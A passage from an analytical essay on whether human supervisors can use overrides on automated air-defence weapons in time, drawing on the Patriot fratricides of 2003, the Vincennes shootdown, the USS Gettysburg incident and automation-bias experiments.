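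Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. Her proposals include better testing, fixed instructions that no language model interprets, and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the result. Fixed instructions would help most in making one judgement cover many strikes. If a captain tells an agent to fire only at aircraft that approach within five miles during the next ten minutes, and the agent cannot change those limits, he has at least judged the kind of strike that follows. If he tells it to keep the ship safe, the agent may classify a fishing boat with a radio as a threat, and his judgement about the squadron doesn't cover the people on the boat.

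## Whether supervisors can use an override in time

If the captain is wrong about the squadron, someone has to notice and stop the gun before it kills the wrong people. Suppose 24 aircraft attack his ship and the gun fires at a new one every five seconds, so the engagement lasts 120 seconds. The officer at the override switch needs 20 seconds to judge one aircraft reliably, so she can judge at most 120 ÷ 20 = 6 of the 24.

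Even six is optimistic, because if she starts with the first aircraft, the gun will fire at it after five seconds, when she has barely begun to judge it. To use all her time, she must skip to the fourth aircraft, then the eighth, and so on, and ignore the rest. If she also needs 40 seconds to work out that an attack has started and where everyone is, she can judge only four.

A mistake about the whole squadron is easier to correct in time, because the gun fires at only four aircraft in the first 20 seconds.

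Requiring her to approve each shot would not give her more time, but it would change who is harmed when she runs out. If she only has a veto, the gun fires at the 18 aircraft she has not judged. If the gun needs her approval and she judges each aircraft properly first, those 18 reach the ship. She can prevent this by approving everything at once, but then she judges no more than an officer who has a veto and never uses it.

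These figures are invented, and supervisors rarely face 24 attackers. Official inquiries have examined several cases in which air-defence crews had only one or two aircraft to judge and still wrongly fired on them.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot air-defence system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that an operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s.

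On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly, but got no reply because the Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

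The Patriot crew had a minute, three times as long as the officer in the invented example needs for one aircraft, but they were poorly prepared to use it. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's, and were broad enough to fit a jet starting its descent. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to identify false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could see little of what else was in the sky. The board of inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters, not that a computer was choosing the targets.

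The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would probably have been enough even if the crew had not identified the aircraft themselves, but their training discouraged it.

It isn't clear whether the crew wrongly approved the shot or failed to veto it. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile, but not which mode the system was in. Hawley partly blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The American investigation, as reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. If so, closer compliance with those rules would not have prevented the two men's deaths.

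### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before the Patriot fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone readied a launcher. The order to ready a launcher served as approval, which made an on-the-loop weapon work almost like an in-the-loop one.

On 2 April, the radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare them, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed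 the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this account, two batteries and the command centre each mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

If Hawley is right, the officer approved a shot without meaning to, and a clearer display or a differently worded order might have saved the pilot. If Central Command is right, the people involved did mean to fire, and having more of them made the mistake harder to catch. In both accounts, the safeguard that commanders had added after the Tornado failed.

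An override is of little use to a supervisor who doesn't know that anything is wrong. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight while there was still a chance. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since he doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at a friendly aircraft.

### A human decision to fire

A human who makes the decision to fire, rather than supervising a computer, can also have very little time. Captain Rogers of the USS Vincennes made that decision himself when he shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes senior officers' reviews of how much time he had. General Crist, who led Central Command, counted seven minutes and five seconds from the ship's first detection of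 the airliner to the order to fire. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, and Crist put his real "decision window" at less than one minute.

Rogers was busy fighting Iranian gunboats, which he considered the greater danger. A crew member had picked up a military identification signal, possibly from a different aircraft on the ground, and announced that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's air-warfare officer wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. Rogers waited because the ship had detected none of the electronic emissions he expected from a fighter.

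His caution did not help, because the information he received got worse. Another crew member reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although the display at his station would have shown it climbing. The air-warfare officer passed on the false report without looking at the console in front of him, which showed the correct altitude. He later explained that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. Medical experts suggested that the crew member who made the false reports had experienced "scenario fulfillment", which is much like the confirmation bias that Heller describes.

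Crist thought the last false report might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this, because an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked the ship. Both defended the order to fire, given what Captain Rogers had been told. But they were judging their own side, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, so the timings and the ship's recordings are better evidence than their verdict on Rogers.

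The case doesn't show that an automatic weapon would have spared the airliner. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised the Aegis system as able to identify types of aircraft. A computer programmed not to fire at climbing aircraft might not have fired, but one programmed to fire at any aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would have killed the same 290 people.

### Five minutes without an order

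A radio message that the aircraft are friendly should be enough to make an officer stop the gun, but a crew in the Red Sea responded poorly to a very similar warning in December 2024.

The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. Its crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis in Yemen. The two men in the leading jet ejected before the missile hit, and the other missile narrowly missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed symbols for friendly aircraft where a hostile missile was supposed to be. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

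The missiles left the ship about a minute apart, so an order within seconds of the first warning might have prevented the launch at the second jet. After five minutes, it was much too late. The crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists many reasons for the confusion. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft kept failing, and the people on watch did not know it was out of order. The data link between ships and aircraft had been unreliable for weeks. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. The crew ignored or did not hear calls for a ceasefire. The investigators judged that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the commanding officer, who had lost track of the situation.

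The Gettysburg case is evidence against relying on an override to correct mistakes about a whole engagement. The signs that something was wrong were about as clear as such signs get, and noticing them did not require anyone to identify one aircraft among forty. They still had to reach someone with the authority to stop the firing, who had to believe them and act. An officer whose only job was to watch for such signs, with a switch and orders to use it, might have acted much faster. That possibility is a reason to create the job, but it is not good evidence that existing crews already do it.

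### Approval compared with a veto

These cases don't show that approval is better or worse than a veto. Humans decided to fire from the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, and the Patriot accidents involved both human orders and automatic firing. The inquiries also don't show how often a veto works, because there may be no inquiry when a supervisor stops a bad shot and nobody dies.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, had twelve people control one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The participants did the work manually, approved what the computer proposed, or let the computer act unless they vetoed it. The computer's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others. Approval had some clear performance advantages over both the veto and manual control.

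This result modestly supports Miller's preference for in-the-loop weapons where they work. Having to approve each action may keep people more attentive than watching does. But the study had only twelve participants, none of them under fire, and its computers are more than twenty years out of date. Four drones also leave far more time for each decision than 24 attacking aircraft do. The advantage might well disappear once there are more proposals than a person can read.

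The US military's response to losing the F/A-18 shows how much requiring approval can weaken a defence. According to Hawley, the Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required them to get specific permission each time. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to do that. MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) slides on the Patriot give a total flight time of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another, and a crew has only part of that time to act. In Hawley's opinion, the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

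### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The general who asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the Patriot accidents complained of his operators' "absolute trust in automation". He also asked how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) warns against blaming the operators too much. Tests had already shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but little of this information reached the people who used it. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the crew without checking whether people could do it. In one sense, the operators did exactly what the Army had taught them to do. An Army board criticised the training as "rote drills" and called the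 Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) similarly argue that as air defence systems in general became more automated, the human role shrank until it was often meaningless. They think operators have real control only if they understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation, and can question its output. The operators who shot down the Tornado plainly did not know enough about the situation, and their training discouraged them from questioning the system.

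Experiments suggest that the problem isn't confined to badly trained soldiers. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed people images and asked them to tell enemies from civilians and decide whether to kill. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, the participants usually changed their minds, and their decisions became considerably less accurate. The participants had the final say, so this result counts against requiring human approval at least as much as against relying on a veto.

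Automation bias does not fall steadily as people become more familiar with AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If supervisors are similar, a short introductory course could lead them to rely too much on AI.

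The exact rates in these experiments would not carry over to a warship. The participants were mostly members of the public who had not spent years with the equipment, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Danger might make supervisors more careful, but it might also make them readier to fire. The tendency to defer to a machine that sounds confident probably does carry over, since the Patriot crews showed it in a real war. Holbrook's participants formed their own opinion before they heard the robot's assessment. A supervisor at an override switch often sees the computer's classification first, so she may be even more likely to defer than they were.

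### When trusting the machine is reasonable

A supervisor who lets a strike proceed isn't always showing bias. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths. The trouble was that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile.

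A hypothetical error rate shows why this matters. Suppose the computer never misses a real missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 2,000 for one. If there are 4,000 friendly flights for every real missile, it will raise two false alarms for each genuine one, so two out of three alarms will be false. Now suppose that 24 hostile aircraft attack a ship while one friendly aircraft is nearby. Practically every alarm from the same computer will be genuine. The same trust in the computer would therefore be sensible on the ship but reckless in Iraq.

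In the 2003 Iraq war, two of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board thought the Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky with many friendly aircraft.

The stakes can also make a veto hard to use. According to estimates in the MIT slides, failing to launch at a real missile could lead to thousands of deaths, whereas a mistaken launch at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If the figures are 1,000 and ten, and there is only a 1% chance that the target is a missile, holding fire leads to 10 deaths on average and firing leads to 9.9. A supervisor who sought only to minimise expected deaths would therefore veto the launch only if she were about 99% sure that the target was friendly.

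Many people, including Miller, reject that way of deciding. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor cannot wait for more information. It doesn't fit the Tornado case, because the supposed missile was aimed at a single battery. Still, it shows that even an alert, unbiased supervisor may hardly ever press the switch, so the override may do little to protect a friendly pilot.

### Delays, displays, crews and missions

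Defenders of the override can reply that these problems come from bad equipment and bad training, which engineers and commanders can improve. The Tornado case supports this reply, because a short delay before firing, or criteria written for the missiles Iraq actually had, would probably have saved the aircraft.

Miller too proposes a delay before each strike, but the defenders may not have time for one. At 20 seconds each, one officer would need 480 seconds to judge all 24 aircraft in the invented attack, six minutes more than she has. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 90 kilometres in six minutes, so the ship would have to detect the squadron that much farther away. Delays are therefore most useful against a single target or a slow one. They also help only if better information arrives, which it did not on the Vincennes.

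Better displays are a cheaper way to help supervisors. After the Vincennes, Crowe recommended that the large screens the captain watched show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, because those screens could not show altitude in real time. This could well have helped Rogers, who was relying on what others told him. It would have helped the air-warfare officer less, because he already had the altitude in front of him. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, a warning on the Patriot that "ready" now meant "fire" might have been enough.

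Another remedy is to give each supervisor fewer weapons or targets. Four officers could judge the 24 aircraft in 120 seconds if they divided the work perfectly and the gun did not fire until they finished. But if they all rely on the same faulty radar track, they may only reassure one another, as the Patriot operators did in Central Command's account. A computer could also pick out the doubtful cases for one officer, who could judge five of them in 100 seconds. But it would not have picked out the Tornado, which met all its criteria for a missile.

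The Army changed its training after 2003 and began teaching crews to question the Patriot's classifications, but Hawley says this was not enough. He recommends exposing trainees to difficult cases until they learn when the system deserves trust, and he thinks a supervised weapon is fully automatic in practice if its crew is inadequately trained. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported in 2013 that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, as two earlier tests had also shown. Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those in Iraq still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

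The Gettysburg's crew made some of the same mistakes that the Patriot's crew had made two decades earlier. Since then, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting the software and started 15 training initiatives, according to TWZ. These efforts may work, but better training could take years to improve crews, and a commander who has to decide today whether to rely on an override should judge it by how well his current crew can use it.

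Hawley is also pessimistic about what training can achieve. He thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in when it fails, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex one reliably. If he is right, requiring human approval would avoid some of the problem by giving people more to do, but it would not help when a real attack came too fast for anyone to approve a response.

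Hawley still thinks automatic modes are clearly necessary for a narrower mission, defending against large numbers of incoming ballistic missiles, where supervisors who trust the system too little could be as dangerous as those who trust it too much. Miller's ship is similar, as long as the sea is empty and practically everything approaching is hostile. The computer will then make few mistakes that matter, so the officer will rarely have to catch one.

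But this remedy reduces the need for the override without making it more effective. A navy that adopts it depends mainly on the captain's judgement about where and when to use automatic mode. The officer responsible for the override may go years without needing to use it, and Hawley warns that operators who rarely intervene are slower to notice when something goes wrong. If the navy wants her to be able to stop the gun in time, it will have to make her practise on friendly squadrons, broken transponders and false tracks, and measure how often she succeeds.
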